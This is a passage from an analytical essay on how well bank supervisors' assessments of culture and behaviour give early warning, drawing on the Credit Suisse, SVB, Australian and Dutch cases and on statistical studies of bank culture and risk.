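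Supporters of the changes make much the same complaint as the Dutch lawyer. One commenter on the OCC and FDIC proposal argued that examiners had moved decisions from public rule-making into private supervision, one bank at a time. Another said that a high share of findings concerned non-financial matters, which were taking up more and more staff time. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, expects less overreach and more consistency if supervisors change their habits. The OCC estimates that the 986 institutions it supervises will save more than $100 million a year in total, or about $100,000 each.

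The Federal Reserve also now requires examiners to describe a fault so plainly that a typical bank employee would know what fixing it would look like. DNB could adopt this requirement without giving up its method, and doing so would help the Dutch bankers who couldn't tell what DNB wanted.

Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor and still a governor of the Federal Reserve, has made the most detailed case against the changes. Barr (2025), in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, argues that weak management "rarely shows up first as a capital or liquidity problem" but appears earlier, in unclear responsibilities and in concerns that nobody passes up to senior managers. He gives the example of a bank with very poor anti-money-laundering controls that might escape a formal finding until it had broken the law or examiners could show material financial harm. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed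 CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, similarly warns that less scrutiny of management would blind supervisors to future trouble.

The agencies reply that examiners can still act early. They cite Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. They argue that during 2022 examiners could have considered a large rise in interest rates reasonably foreseeable and issued a finding about the bank's exposure to it. That may be right, but it is easier to say in hindsight. At the start of 2022, an examiner would have had to defend the forecast against a bank that was free to dispute it. The OCC concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks, though it considers this unlikely.

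The agencies also have not removed the discretion that banks complained about. They declined to attach a percentage to "likely" or an amount to "material" because they thought numbers would give a false sense of precision. When the FFIEC consulted on the new ratings, banks, credit unions and supervisors all objected that "material financial risk" was legally ambiguous, according to Campbell (2026) in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*.

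*In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management* (Scott, 2026) proposes that regulators keep judging management but agree with banks and others on protocols for evidence, methods of analysis and illustrative metrics. The protocols are the most promising part. For instance, a regulator could require examiners to reconstruct two decisions and find the same fault in both before they criticise a board. That would restrain examiners without making them wait until a loss was likely. Metrics are riskier, because banks could improve the numbers without improving their behaviour.

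Much of the American dispute is over whether assessments of behaviour give early warning of financial trouble. Opponents of the rule told the OCC and FDIC that weak policies and procedures could be early signs of it. The agencies answered that the opponents had not demonstrated the link and that it didn't match the agencies' own experience. Barr cites research by OCC economists that found the management rating helps predict a bank's performance. If assessments of behaviour do give early warning, the new tests will leave supervisors less time to act when they need it most, but if they don't, DNB's orange ratings are hard to justify too.

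## Testing the assessments against bank failures and scandals

If the behaviour of a bank's leaders gives early warning of trouble, supervisors should have recorded warnings before the big bank failures and scandals of recent years. Three questions help to check this: had a supervisor recorded a warning about behaviour before the event, was it specific enough to act on, and did anyone act on it?

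A warning counts as on record only if it appears in a dated document. Supervisors' later recollections don't count, because people's memories change to fit the outcome. A specific warning names a group or a practice and explains what could go wrong. A warning such as "The bank should strengthen its governance" is seldom useful, because it applies to nearly every bank. The last question needs separate answers for the supervisor and the bank, because a supervisor can press hard for change and the bank may still not change.

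If nobody warned of the problem before a bank failed, the assessors missed it or never looked for it. If somebody gave a specific warning and the bank failed anyway, the assessment worked and the fault lay in the supervision that followed.

| Bank and event | Warning on record? | Specific? | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse, collapse in 2023 | Yes, for years | Partly | Yes, without lasting effect |
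| Silicon Valley Bank, collapse in 2023 | Yes | On governance, but less so on interest rates | Too slowly |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia, money-laundering case in 2017 | None in public | – | – |
| ANZ, bond-trading problems made public in 2024 | Yes, from 2019 | No | Partly |
| ING and ABN AMRO, money-laundering settlements in 2018 and 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Outside the Netherlands, the warnings came mostly from inspections, investigations and banks' self-assessments. Those cases test whether bad behaviour is an early sign of trouble, but they provide little evidence about DNB's method for detecting it.

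### Credit Suisse

In March 2023 customers of Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two global banks, withdrew money so fast that the bank was close to insolvency, and the Swiss authorities helped its rival UBS take it over. Nine months later the bank's supervisor, FINMA, published an account of its work there, *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023). The report lists 43 preliminary investigations of the bank since 2012, nine reprimands, 16 criminal charges and 11 completed enforcement proceedings. Between 2018 and 2022 FINMA also carried out 108 on-site reviews and recorded 382 points on which the bank had to act, classing 113 of them as high-risk or critical.

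FINMA also told the bank's board of directors that the bank lacked an adequate risk culture, had too much appetite for risk given the state of its controls, and didn't hold its business divisions responsible for their actions. In 2018, after finding weak defences against money laundering, FINMA ordered the bank to strengthen the board's supervision and promote a better compliance culture. In 2020 it moved the bank into red, the highest of its four risk categories.

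The red rating is the best evidence in any of these cases that the assessments can give early warning. FINMA gave it about three years before the collapse, in a year when Credit Suisse made a profit of CHF 2.7 billion. But investors already had other reasons to worry, which weakens the evidence. The bank had lost money every year from 2015 to 2017, and in 2019 newspapers reported that it had put some of its senior executives under surveillance.

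FINMA's warnings varied in how specific they were. In 2020 it investigated funds that Credit Suisse ran with Greensill Capital, a firm that paid companies' suppliers early and collected the money from the companies later. FINMA found problems with side letters, agreements that affected the funds' investors, and with how the bank disclosed them internally. It also reprimanded the bank for how it had supplied information to FINMA. The bank reprimanded the employees involved but kept them. In March 2021 it closed the funds at short notice, with about $10 billion of clients' money in them. FINMA had therefore warned about the right product, but it was concerned more with disclosure than with whether the money would be repaid. FINMA (2023) later concluded that the bank had seriously breached supervisory law in its dealings with Greensill.

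In the same month, the collapse of the investment firm Archegos cost Credit Suisse over $5 billion, more than any other bank lost. FINMA (2023) found that Credit Suisse had "seriously and systematically" violated the law in its dealings with Archegos. After the Greensill and Archegos scandals, FINMA judged the bank's leaders much more pointedly, writing to its chair that it doubted whether the managers then in charge could run the bank in difficult situations or strike the right balance between risk and return. The letter came well before Credit Suisse itself collapsed, so it could count as an early warning of that collapse but not of the two scandals.

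The number of criticisms also makes the record hard to interpret. A supervisor that notes 382 faults at one bank has probably mentioned something related to whatever goes wrong next. Judging whether FINMA foresaw the collapse would require a record, made at the time, of which few faults it considered most likely to make the bank fail.

FINMA demanded more capital and banned new products that would add risk or complexity in two divisions. By the end of 2022 the bank had replaced 11 of the 13 members of its executive board. A new chair, António Horta-Osório, said every employee was first of all a risk manager and encouraged staff to speak up about weaknesses. He resigned in January 2022 following an internal investigation, less than nine months after he arrived. FINMA thinks his measures never took full effect.

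Credit Suisse's pay practices contradicted what its chair told staff. Over its last ten financial years, the bank made a total net loss of CHF 2.1 billion and awarded more than CHF 33 billion in variable pay. FINMA found that breaking rules had too little effect on employees' bonuses, and that high-ranking employees did disproportionately well even when involved in disciplinary cases. An assessor would have had good reason to give the bonus records more weight than the chair's speeches.

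The Swiss Parliament's *Lessons from the Credit Suisse Crisis* (2024) reports the findings of an investigation committee that held 79 hearings and analysed over 30,000 pages. The committee blamed the bank's directors and executives, who had "defied numerous interventions by FINMA". It found that FINMA's supervision was intensive but lacked impact, and that no misconduct by the authorities had caused the crisis. FINMA had an obvious interest in showing that it had warned the bank, so it matters that an outside body with access to the files confirmed the warnings.

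FINMA and the committee disagree about whether FINMA could have done more. FINMA (2023) says it had "exhausted its options and legal powers". Swiss law requires the people who run a bank to guarantee proper business conduct. FINMA can withdraw its recognition of that guarantee, which would in effect remove them, and the committee regretted that FINMA had never used this power. FINMA did open proceedings against individual managers, but it had to prove that each one was personally to blame for a serious breach.

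In its reply to the inquiry, FINMA (2024) stressed that enforcement reaches its limits when the people responsible are unwilling to change, and asked for powers to impose fines and hold senior managers to account. CDBF's Swiss legal commentary on FINMA's earlier report is titled *FINMA's admission of helplessness*. That seems a little harsh, because FINMA left a power unused, which is better evidence of caution than of helplessness.

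FINMA didn't lack staff either. From 2020 to 2022, the equivalent of about 58 full-time FINMA staff worked on the two large banks each year, and outside auditors and investigators did another 37 person-years of work annually on Credit Suisse. DNB's whole behavioural team had about ten people. More assessors would probably not have saved Credit Suisse, because FINMA already knew that the bank's culture was poor.

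Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements until the end, which fits DNB's idea that a bank's figures can look healthy when its behaviour is not. But FINMA had made the bank's capital look stronger than it was. In 2017 it granted a concession, known as the regulatory filter, that softened the effect of a stricter way of valuing subsidiaries. The parliamentary committee found that without the filter the bank would have fallen slightly short of its capital requirements in 2021 and far short in 2022. FINMA's red rating would still have come before the capital figures showed a problem, but by about a year instead of three.

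Behaviour was only one of the causes. FINMA also blames a strategy that the bank kept changing and never carried out consistently, and the final run on the bank followed a panic about US banks. Without that panic, the new managers might have had more time, though the bank had already come close to insolvency in late 2022.

### Silicon Valley Bank

The American panic began with Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March 2023. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. According to the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as comparable banks.

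Several of these findings concerned how the bank's leaders ran it. In May 2022, ten months before the failure, examiners issued serious findings about the board's oversight, risk management and internal audit, and that summer they lowered the bank's rating for governance. These warnings were fairly specific about who had to improve. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022.

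The examiners were less clear about the danger. They still rated the bank's handling of market risk, which includes interest rate risk, as satisfactory. They planned to lower that rating and were preparing an enforcement action about governance, but the bank failed first. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly, partly because of a shift towards less assertive supervision.

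Nobody assessed the bank's culture the way DNB does. The Federal Reserve has no such programme, and its examiners looked at committees, reports and audit work. A psychologist might have asked why directors tolerated a vacant risk post while interest rates were rising, or why executives changed the assumptions in a model that showed too much risk, though those questions are easy to think of in hindsight. The examiners already had enough evidence in mid-2022 to press harder, so a behavioural assessment would have helped mainly if it had made them more willing to do so.

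The case also counts against waiting for signs of financial harm before supervisors act. Supervisors found weaknesses in governance before the run, but the delay in acting on them used up most of the warning time. However, many American banks had unresolved findings about governance in 2022 and very few of them failed, so the case doesn't show that weak governance reliably predicts failure.

### Two Australian banks

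The inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia began after a scandal had become public. In August 2017 the country's financial intelligence agency, Austrac, sued the bank for breaking money-laundering law more than 53,000 times, mostly by failing to report large cash deposits at its machines on time. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) then appointed a panel of three to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability. The panel reported in May 2018, and the bank later agreed to pay a penalty of A$700 million to settle Austrac's case.

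APRA began assessing risk culture in 2015, two years before Austrac's lawsuit. Any warning it gave the Commonwealth Bank about complacency in that time was not public. The panel's findings that success had made the board complacent are convincing, but the panel knew what had gone wrong before it began its review. If it had studied the bank in 2014, when profits were high and the missing reports were still unknown, it might have described the same directors as calm and experienced.

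The inquiry was more useful at other banks. APRA asked the rest of the industry to assess itself against the panel's findings. In July 2019, after reading the results, APRA made ANZ and two other large banks each hold an extra A$500 million of capital. This gave ANZ a formal warning several years before its next scandal.

This warning concerned non-financial risk in general, meaning the risk of loss from misconduct, faulty systems and breaches of the law, and did not single out ANZ's bond traders. Two other banks received the same add-on. In 2023 ANZ helped the Australian government sell A$14 billion of bonds, and the markets regulator began to investigate whether ANZ's trading had pushed the price down at the government's expense. ANZ had also overstated how much government debt it traded. In September 2025 it agreed to pay A$240 million in penalties for these and other failings.

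In August 2024 APRA raised the add-on to A$750 million and made ANZ commission an independent review of its markets business, which the consultancy Oliver Wyman carried out. According to APRA (2025), the reviewers saw some improvement in culture and conduct there but identified deeper causes of the problems and cautioned that other parts of the bank might have the same weaknesses. In April 2025 APRA raised the add-on again, to A$1 billion, and accepted a legally binding undertaking from the bank.

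ANZ had started a programme of repairs before the scandal. APRA accepted that ANZ had made progress on a framework, a system and an operating model for managing these risks, but concluded that finishing the programme would not by itself fix the weaknesses, which were still present across the bank. A bank can apparently spend years building formal risk management under pressure from its regulator and still have what APRA calls "a reactive risk culture".

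The new undertaking puts more emphasis on behaviour. ANZ had to hire an independent reviewer to identify the root causes and "behavioural drivers" of its weaknesses. It also had to link senior managers' pay to fixing them. ANZ (2025) reported that APRA approved the resulting plan in November 2025. By then Promontory, the consultancy that checks the bank's progress, had judged the programme's design appropriate.

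Promontory's first progress report came out on 30 April 2026 and covers the six months to the end of March. According to ANZ (2026), the report focuses on whether the bank had set up the programme properly and on the programme's early results. That is reasonable for the first six months, but ANZ had already made this kind of progress once. The better test will be whether traders and their managers start to report problems before APRA finds them.

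ANZ also shows that whether a warning counts as correct depends on how failure is defined. APRA says the bank is financially sound, with robust capital and liquidity. The 2019 warning was therefore a false alarm if only collapses count as failures, but correct if scandals count too. APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said the regulator was "not prepared to wait" for a serious problem to develop. That policy is sensible, but a supervisor that follows it will seldom find out whether the problem would have developed.

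### The Dutch record

The Netherlands should offer the best test because DNB's programme has run the longest. Since it began, two of the country's three largest banks have paid settlements over money laundering. ING paid €775 million in 2018 because it had failed for years to check its customers properly. ABN AMRO paid €480 million in 2021 for similar failings between 2014 and 2020, all after DNB had started to examine behaviour.

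DNB blamed the problem partly on attitudes. In September 2018 it told the finance minister that ING was not the only case and that institutions were not taking their responsibilities seriously enough, according to DutchNews.nl's *More Dutch banks are not taking money laundering seriously* (2018). It wanted executives to give a "personal commitment" to keeping their banks out of financial crime. The minister agreed and told parliament that culture begins with the management board.

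An outsider can't tell whether DNB's assessments missed the problems at these two banks, because the findings about each institution "are and will remain confidential", according to VoxEU. DNB may never have examined the relevant part of either bank, may have examined both boards and found nothing wrong, or may have warned them and seen too little change. Only the second would be a miss, and the third would resemble Credit Suisse. DNB probably did examine at least one of the two, since it says that its early assessments included "the large and significant banks".

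DNB could also reply that a board examination isn't designed to find gaps in customer checks. This is a fair point about any single examination, since each has its own central question, but it is less convincing for the programme as a whole. DNB claims that behaviour is a cause of many recurring problems, and it has examined banks specifically to find such causes. If executives treated the fight against money laundering as a job for junior staff, their discussions of strategy and cost might have revealed this.

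SNS Reaal, the one Dutch bank to collapse during the programme's early years, is not much of a test of the assessments either. The state nationalised it in February 2013 after large losses on property loans. Most of the trouble came from a property lender that the bank had bought in 2006, years before DNB employed a psychologist. An assessment in 2011 could have shown how the board dealt with the losses, but by then it was too late to stop the purchase.

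An older case at ABN AMRO is a clearer example of a failed assessment. Before DNB's programme existed, outside reviewers examined the bank's board and found no serious problems, but it later became clear that the board had been performing very badly. The reviewers were not supervisors, and boards usually hire such reviewers themselves, which gives the reviewers a reason to be tactful. Still, they had looked directly at how the board worked, and their report would have reassured readers.

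Any assessment that can miss problems can also give false reassurance. One banker told Conley and colleagues how his bank reacted to a good result from DNB: "They said your culture's okay; why should we ask questions?" If the result was wrong, DNB had given the directors a reason to stop looking for problems.

### DNB's evidence that the programme works

DNB has always said that its programme works. In its 2015 book, it claims to have identified risks in behaviour and, in most cases, reduced them. It also reports that supervisory boards were holding executives to account for culture more often and stepping in sooner when a board worked badly. In its Dutch brochure of the same year, DNB says that the great majority of institutions where it found essential risks then took action.

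These facts describe what banks did after an examination, but they don't establish that the banks became safer. ANZ acted for years on APRA's concerns, and Credit Suisse set up a board committee on conduct and financial crime, a register of conflicts of interest and a list of the responsibilities of its roughly 600 most senior managers. DNB also judges for itself whether the institutions have changed, with the same methods it used to find the fault.

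An outside consultancy's favourable evaluation of the programme has similar limits. DNB's account does not identify the consultancy or who commissioned it. It was probably DNB, in which case the consultancy was reporting to the organisation it was judging. Its conclusions also concern how people regarded the method. To find out whether the warnings were accurate, the consultancy would have had to compare the early reports with what happened next.

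Conley and colleagues were more cautious. They found the response to the programme generally positive but wrote that its tangible effect "remains unproven". They had no measure of how banks behaved before and after, so they couldn't have proved an effect even if there was one. They also thought it was too early to draw practical conclusions and doubted that DNB would ever find a single measure that settled the question.

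Their sample may leave out some of the programme's successes. One large bank discussed the researchers' request at board level before declining it. The researchers suggest that some of the bankers who declined may have had an examination that went badly, with criticism, compulsory changes and return visits. Such examinations would be the most likely to have had an effect, but also the ones bankers least wanted to discuss. These bankers might also have given the most damaging evidence against the method, so their absence doesn't clearly bias the findings for or against it.

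Conley and colleagues also doubted that the programme would work outside the Netherlands. Many of the people they interviewed described Dutch business as unusually "horizontal", meaning that people of different rank expect to work things out together. A supervisor that relies more on persuasion than on orders may do well with directors who expect this, but badly with those who are used to dealing with regulators through their lawyers.

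DNB's 2023 review is some evidence against this worry. It covered foreign banks as well as Dutch ones, and found the same patterns of behaviour at many of them. So assessors can carry out the examinations abroad and get results. DNB has published little on whether foreign boards change as much afterwards. Credit Suisse is a discouraging example, because its leaders resisted a supervisor that could do far more than persuade them.

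### Hindsight and the failures that never happened

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 by giving people accounts of obscure historical events. People who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely than people who had to guess, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. An investigator who reads a failed bank's minutes also knows the outcome. A short discussion of a loan looks negligent if the borrower went bankrupt, even though the same discussion would have looked efficient if the borrower had repaid.

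The first of the three questions matters because restricting the evidence to dated warnings removes part of the problem. Some of it remains because someone still chooses which cases to study, and every bank in the table is there because something went wrong. A fair count would include banks that received equally severe warnings and then went ten years without a failure or scandal, but supervisors rarely publish those cases. FINMA, for instance, would have to disclose which other banks it has rated red.

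A warning to a bank that later got into trouble is better evidence that the assessments work when the supervisor gives few warnings, or when the banks it warned fare clearly worse than the banks it cleared. DNB found essential risks in 63% of its examinations. If it had assigned those findings at random, it would still have warned, on average, 63% of the institutions that later got into trouble. A journalist who then searched the files would usually find a warning and might conclude that DNB had foreseen the trouble.

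Successful prevention creates the opposite problem. Suppose that in 2012 DNB persuaded a board to involve its risk department earlier, and the board then turned down a takeover that would have ruined the bank. No one would hear about the failure that was avoided, and the warning would look like a false alarm. The better a supervisor is at getting banks to change, the more often this will happen.

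The small number of banks makes an effect even harder to detect. Suppose DNB had examined 20 different banks, and each would have had a one in ten chance of a major scandal over the next decade without the programme. On average, two of them would have had one. If the programme halved the risk, the average would fall to one. But even if the programme had no effect, there would be about a 39% chance that no more than one bank had a scandal, so that result would not show whether the programme had worked.

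The delay between bad behaviour and the damage it causes makes the assessments even harder to test. VoxEU calls it an established fact that this damage takes quite some time to appear. That is plausible, but unless someone specifies how long, no warning can be proved wrong. A supervisor that warned a bank in 2012 could still claim to have been right if the bank had a scandal in 2030.

Supervisors could deal with some of this with little extra work. At the end of each examination, the team could write down what it expects to happen if the bank doesn't change, by when, and how likely it thinks this is. For example, it might give a 30% chance that within three years the bank will make a large purchase against the advice of its risk staff. It would also make forecasts for the boards it rates green. Someone outside the programme would keep the forecasts and later compare them with what happened.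 Because the forecasts would cover decisions as well as disasters, the team would learn something about their accuracy within a few years, even if no bank failed.

An outside body could also review the old files. The Swiss inquiry read confidential documents about a single bank, and its published conclusions settled whether FINMA had warned the bank. A Dutch inquiry with similar access could establish whether DNB had examined the boards of ING and ABN AMRO, what it told them and what they did in response. The inquiry should also read the files of a few banks that stayed out of trouble, preferably before learning which banks those are. Until such an inquiry takes place, the best public evidence that supervisors can warn banks early about behaviour comes from Switzerland, where the supervisor did not use DNB's method and the bank still collapsed.

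## Testing culture measures with statistics

Unlike case histories, statistical studies can include banks that stayed out of trouble. Researchers have compared the culture of many banks with their later risk, surveyed thousands of employees, and tested bankers' honesty in an experiment. These studies test the assumption that a bank's culture is connected with how much danger it is in, which is more basic than the question of whether DNB's ratings are accurate. None of them tests the ratings.

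### A culture score for British banks

The most relevant study comes from the Bank of England, which supervises British banks through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). In *Organisational culture and bank risk*, Suss, Bholat and colleagues (2021) measured the culture of 150 banks and building societies (lenders owned by their customers) without asking anyone about it. They distrust surveys, interviews and observation, partly because people who know they are being studied may try to make a good impression. Those methods are among DNB's main tools, so the study is closer to a test of a rival method than of DNB's.

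*Quantifying culture and its implications for bank riskiness*, a post on the Bank's staff blog, describes how the researchers grouped 20 indicators from six sources under five aspects of culture. Many of the indicators are available only to regulators.

| Aspect of culture | What the researchers looked at |
|---|---|
| Attention to detail | Whether the bank's regulatory data were accurate and on time |
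| Inclusivity | The mix of genders and ages at senior levels |
| Customer orientation | The number, value and outcomes of complaints |
| Attitude to risk | Risk weights compared with those of other banks, and capital add-ons |
| Integrity | The frequency and cost of internal fraud, and whistleblowers' reports to the PRA |

Risk weights are percentages that determine how much capital a bank needs for each type of asset, with higher percentages for riskier assets. The researchers converted each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1 and took a simple average to give each bank one culture score. A simple average is easy to check, but it gives the age mix of senior staff the same importance as losses from fraud.

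Building societies tended to score better than banks. The average for the whole sector neither improved nor worsened between 2014 and 2020, the period the data cover according to O'Connor's *Efficacy of staff surveys for measuring culture questioned*.

To measure risk, the researchers mainly used the z-score, or distance to default. A standard deviation describes how widely figures typically vary around their average. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a bank's return on its assets would have to fall before the losses used up its equity:

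z = (average return on assets + equity ÷ assets) ÷ standard deviation of the return on assets

A higher z-score means a safer bank. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of assets and €8 billion of equity, and earns 0.5% of its assets in an average year. If the standard deviation of its return is 0.5 percentage points, its z-score is (0.5 + 8) ÷ 0.5 = 17. If its return varies twice as much but its capital and average profit are the same, its z-score falls to 8.5.

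The researchers then tested whether a bank's culture score helped predict its z-score two years later. They controlled for the bank's size, its balance sheet features and conditions that affected every bank in the same quarter. A one standard deviation improvement in culture was associated with 25% less risk. Suss and colleagues report similar results over other time horizons and with other measures of risk, and conclude that culture is "a leading indicator" of a bank's risk.

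### What the score may be picking up

The blog post opens with a stronger claim, that banks two standard deviations below the average have a 50% higher risk of failure. But the researchers analysed distance to default, and hardly any banks fail within six years. The z-score is better for ranking banks than for estimating how many will fail. If profits followed a bell curve, a bank whose z-score fell by a quarter, from 17 to about 13, would still have practically no chance of failing. Real losses are more extreme than a bell curve would predict, so the risk is higher, but the z-score doesn't measure how much higher.

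The test is also somewhat circular, because capital add-ons and high risk weights both lower the culture score. The score may therefore predict risk partly because it already contains information about risk, including the supervisor's opinion. However, an add-on also makes a bank hold more equity, which raises its z-score and so weakens the link between low culture scores and risk. The best check is whether the score still predicts risk when it leaves out both indicators.

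Building societies could also account for some of the result. They mostly make ordinary mortgage loans, and they may be safer for that reason rather than because of their culture. The balance sheet controls should remove part of this difference, but a comparison within each group would be more convincing.

The researchers seriously considered whether risk affects culture instead of the other way round. A risky bank might attract people who enjoy taking risks, and they might then make its culture worse. Using culture scores from two years earlier helps only a little, because a bank that was risky in 2016 was probably risky in 2014 too.

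They therefore made two further checks. The first, an instrumental-variable estimate, uses only the differences in culture that come from some outside factor. It works if that factor affects risk only through culture, which researchers can argue for but can't prove from the data. The second, coarsened exact matching, groups banks with similar characteristics and compares those with better and worse cultures inside each group. Both checks supported the view that culture affects risk. However, matching can't account for unmeasured differences between banks. For example, a capable chief executive might both make sure the bank submits its data on time and refuse bad loans, which would make it look as if the bank's punctual culture had made it safe.

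Even if culture affects risk, a supervisor can learn little about boards from the study. None of the 20 indicators shows whether directors challenge the chief executive or when the risk department sees a proposal. The study is better evidence for using existing data to decide which banks to visit.

### How banks could game the indicators

Suss and colleagues warn that their score could stop working if supervisors adopted it. They cite Goodhart's law: once an authority judges people by a measure, they try to improve the measure itself, which makes it less informative. Banks might manipulate the indicators, or improve them by taking staff and money away from equally important work that nobody measures. The researchers expect supervisors would have to change the indicators over time.

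A bank could easily improve its score on some of the indicators without improving its culture. It could hire a few people to check its regulatory data, which would raise its score for attention to detail without affecting how it lends. It could also reduce its complaint count by making the complaints process more tiresome. The number of whistleblowing reports is harder to interpret, because it may be low if little is wrong or if staff are afraid to report. A supervisor that counts reports against a bank also gives managers a reason to discourage them.

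The score worked on data from a period when banks didn't know that anyone was combining these figures into a measure of culture. This is a strength of the study, but it also means the 25% result may not hold once banks know. A supervisor could reduce the problem by using the score only to choose which banks to examine, and basing its findings on the examination. Banks would then gain less from artificially improving their figures, though they might still avoid an examination.

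### Other studies that compare banks

*Does Corporate Culture Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Sila, 2023) uses data on individual loans, which show more directly how culture might lead to losses. Banks whose culture leaned towards aggressive competition approved more applications, lent to weaker borrowers and asked for fewer covenants, the conditions that protect a lender if the borrower's finances get worse. These banks later had larger loan losses and contributed more to risk in the financial system. Banks that emphasised control and safety did the opposite. The findings are useful because supervisors can check these lending decisions. If they think a bank is too competitive, for example, they could look at whether it has been dropping covenants to win business.

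Two European studies are less helpful. Bianchi, Carretta and colleagues (2019), in *Does Espoused Risk Culture Pay?*, built an indicator from the FSB's 2014 framework and found that European banks with a sound risk culture performed better between 2004 and 2017. But they studied the culture that banks profess, which may differ from the culture they have. *Does risk culture matter?* compares a culture score for 81 European banks with their results in the ECB's 2014 stress test, which estimated how they would cope with a severe recession. Banks with better scores did better in the test. However, the result depends on two ratios that describe a bank's capital and the valuation of its assets more than anyone's behaviour. The stress test was also hypothetical, so this study doesn't link culture to actual losses either.

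### What employees report

Elizabeth Sheedy, a finance professor at Macquarie University in Sydney, has used staff surveys, a method the Bank of England researchers distrust. *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions* (Sheedy and Griffin, 2014) draws on 10,730 anonymous responses from 113 business units at three large banks, two Australian and one North American. Between 21% and 41% of the invited employees replied.

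Their questions cover four factors. "Valued" refers to whether the bank really respects risk management. "Proactive" is whether people look for problems and deal with them early. "Manager" is whether an employee's immediate boss sets a good example. "Avoidance" is whether people ignore, play down or excuse risks and policy breaches. A high score is good for the first three factors and bad for avoidance.

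Employees also reported their own behaviour, such as speaking up or bending rules to get work done. Personal characteristics and the bank's formal arrangements, including training and pay, explained 28% of the variation in undesirable behaviour. Adding the four culture factors raised this to 42%. Because culture and formal arrangements overlap, the share attributed to culture depends on the order in which they are entered. When the researchers entered culture before the formal arrangements, it explained 33%. Avoidance had the strongest link with undesirable behaviour. The researchers called it "puzzling" that employees who thought the bank valued risk management reported slightly more undesirable behaviour once the other factors were taken into account.

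The main weakness is that the same people described the culture and the behaviour at the same time. Employees who are angry with a manager may rate everything poorly, which would make the answers correlate even if culture had no effect on behaviour. Sheedy and Griffin (2018), in *Risk governance, structures, culture, and behavior*, later extended the work to seven Australian and Canadian banks and acknowledged that their data can't prove cause and effect.

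The surveys provide better evidence that culture is found at the level of the unit. In about 95% of cases, people in the same unit largely agreed about its culture, but the units differed greatly. The share of favourable scores for avoidance ranged from 28% in the worst unit to 90% in the best, and from 33% to 89% within one bank. A rating of the board can't describe all of these units, which supports bankers' complaint that DNB didn't look far enough below the top.

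Senior staff also viewed the culture more favourably than junior staff did, probably because people hide bad news from their superiors. Assessors who interview only directors will therefore tend to hear an overly positive account, even if every director is sincere.

### Misconduct for the company's benefit

Employees sometimes lie to customers or regulators because this helps the company, at least for a while, and they may expect a bonus or promotion in return. Psychologists call this unethical pro-organisational behaviour, as distinct from misconduct that hurts the employer, such as stealing from it. *The Role of Risk Climate and Ethical Self-interest Climate* (Sheedy, Garcia and Jepsen, 2020) cites Australian firms that charged service fees to customers they knew were dead.

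The researchers surveyed staff at three Australian pension funds and received 167, 319 and 191 complete responses. They measured risk culture with the same four factors and also asked whether colleagues were mostly out for themselves. They measured misconduct by asking how far staff agreed with statements such as "I would misrepresent the truth to make my organisation look good".

In all three funds, people who described their workplace as selfish were more willing to lie for it. Of the four risk culture factors, only avoidance was consistently linked to misconduct. Risk culture made more difference where people saw little selfishness, and Sheedy (2020), in *Revisiting risk culture in financial institutions*, concludes that it "loses its potency" in a self-interested workplace.

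The explanation is plausible. Good risk management makes employees think about fines and lawsuits, but if they don't care about customers, they may not notice the harm that could lead to those penalties. A supervisor that looks only at risk management could approve a firm that manages risk carefully while exploiting its customers. Assessors should also ask what happens to an employee who turns down a profitable sale because it would be bad for the customer, and check the answer against pay records.

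The survey measured staff's willingness to lie but did not record any actual lies. The researchers adjusted for people's tendency to try to make a good impression, which helps, but someone who lies at work may also lie in a survey. Only 14% of staff at the third fund replied. The funds are not banks, though the Australian regulator supervises them in a similar way.

### Experiments on bankers' honesty

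An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving people a chance to cheat. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) tested employees of a large international bank. The researchers recruited about 200 people, according to the University of Zurich. They asked half about their jobs and the other half about their leisure, to make the first group think of themselves as bankers. Everyone then tossed a coin several times in private and reported the results, knowing which side would earn money. Nobody could tell whether an individual had lied, but an honest group should report about 50% winning tosses.

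The leisure group reported winning 51.6% of its tosses and the job group 58.2%, according to Discover magazine. If half of the job group's tosses lost, its members misreported about 16% of those losses (8.2 ÷ 50). Thinking about work did not have this effect on people in other professions, and questions about banking did not make students less honest. The researchers blamed the business culture of banking.

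*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the task with 1,282 people on three continents, including 148 bankers in the Middle East and 620 in Asia and the Pacific. It found some dishonesty, but thinking about work did not significantly increase it.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because banks differ. The later researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). Many of the institutions were worried about bad results, and the researchers therefore expect that only banks with a sound culture agreed to take part. The original study also covered only one bank, so neither study shows how honest bankers are in general.

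The refusals may be the most useful result for supervisors. Researchers need a bank's consent to examine it and supervisors don't, so supervisors could collect much better evidence. The coin task is less relevant to DNB's work because it measures whether individuals cheat for small gains, and a board of honest people can still approve a reckless takeover.

### The evidence on supervision in general

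In July 2025 the Basel Committee published *Lessons on supervisory effectiveness* (Badev, Baztán Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on whether bank supervision works. Badev and colleagues come from several central banks and supervisory authorities, and the views are their own. The review defines effective supervision as finding a bank's weaknesses promptly and making sure the bank fixes them.

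Studies conclude that on-site inspections make banks more cautious. At Italian mutual banks, for example, inspections led banks to recognise more bad loans, and board members became more likely to leave. After inspections in Portugal, banks became less likely to refinance companies that were effectively insolvent, but only in the loan portfolios that inspectors had examined. This suggests that examining one decision may not improve others.

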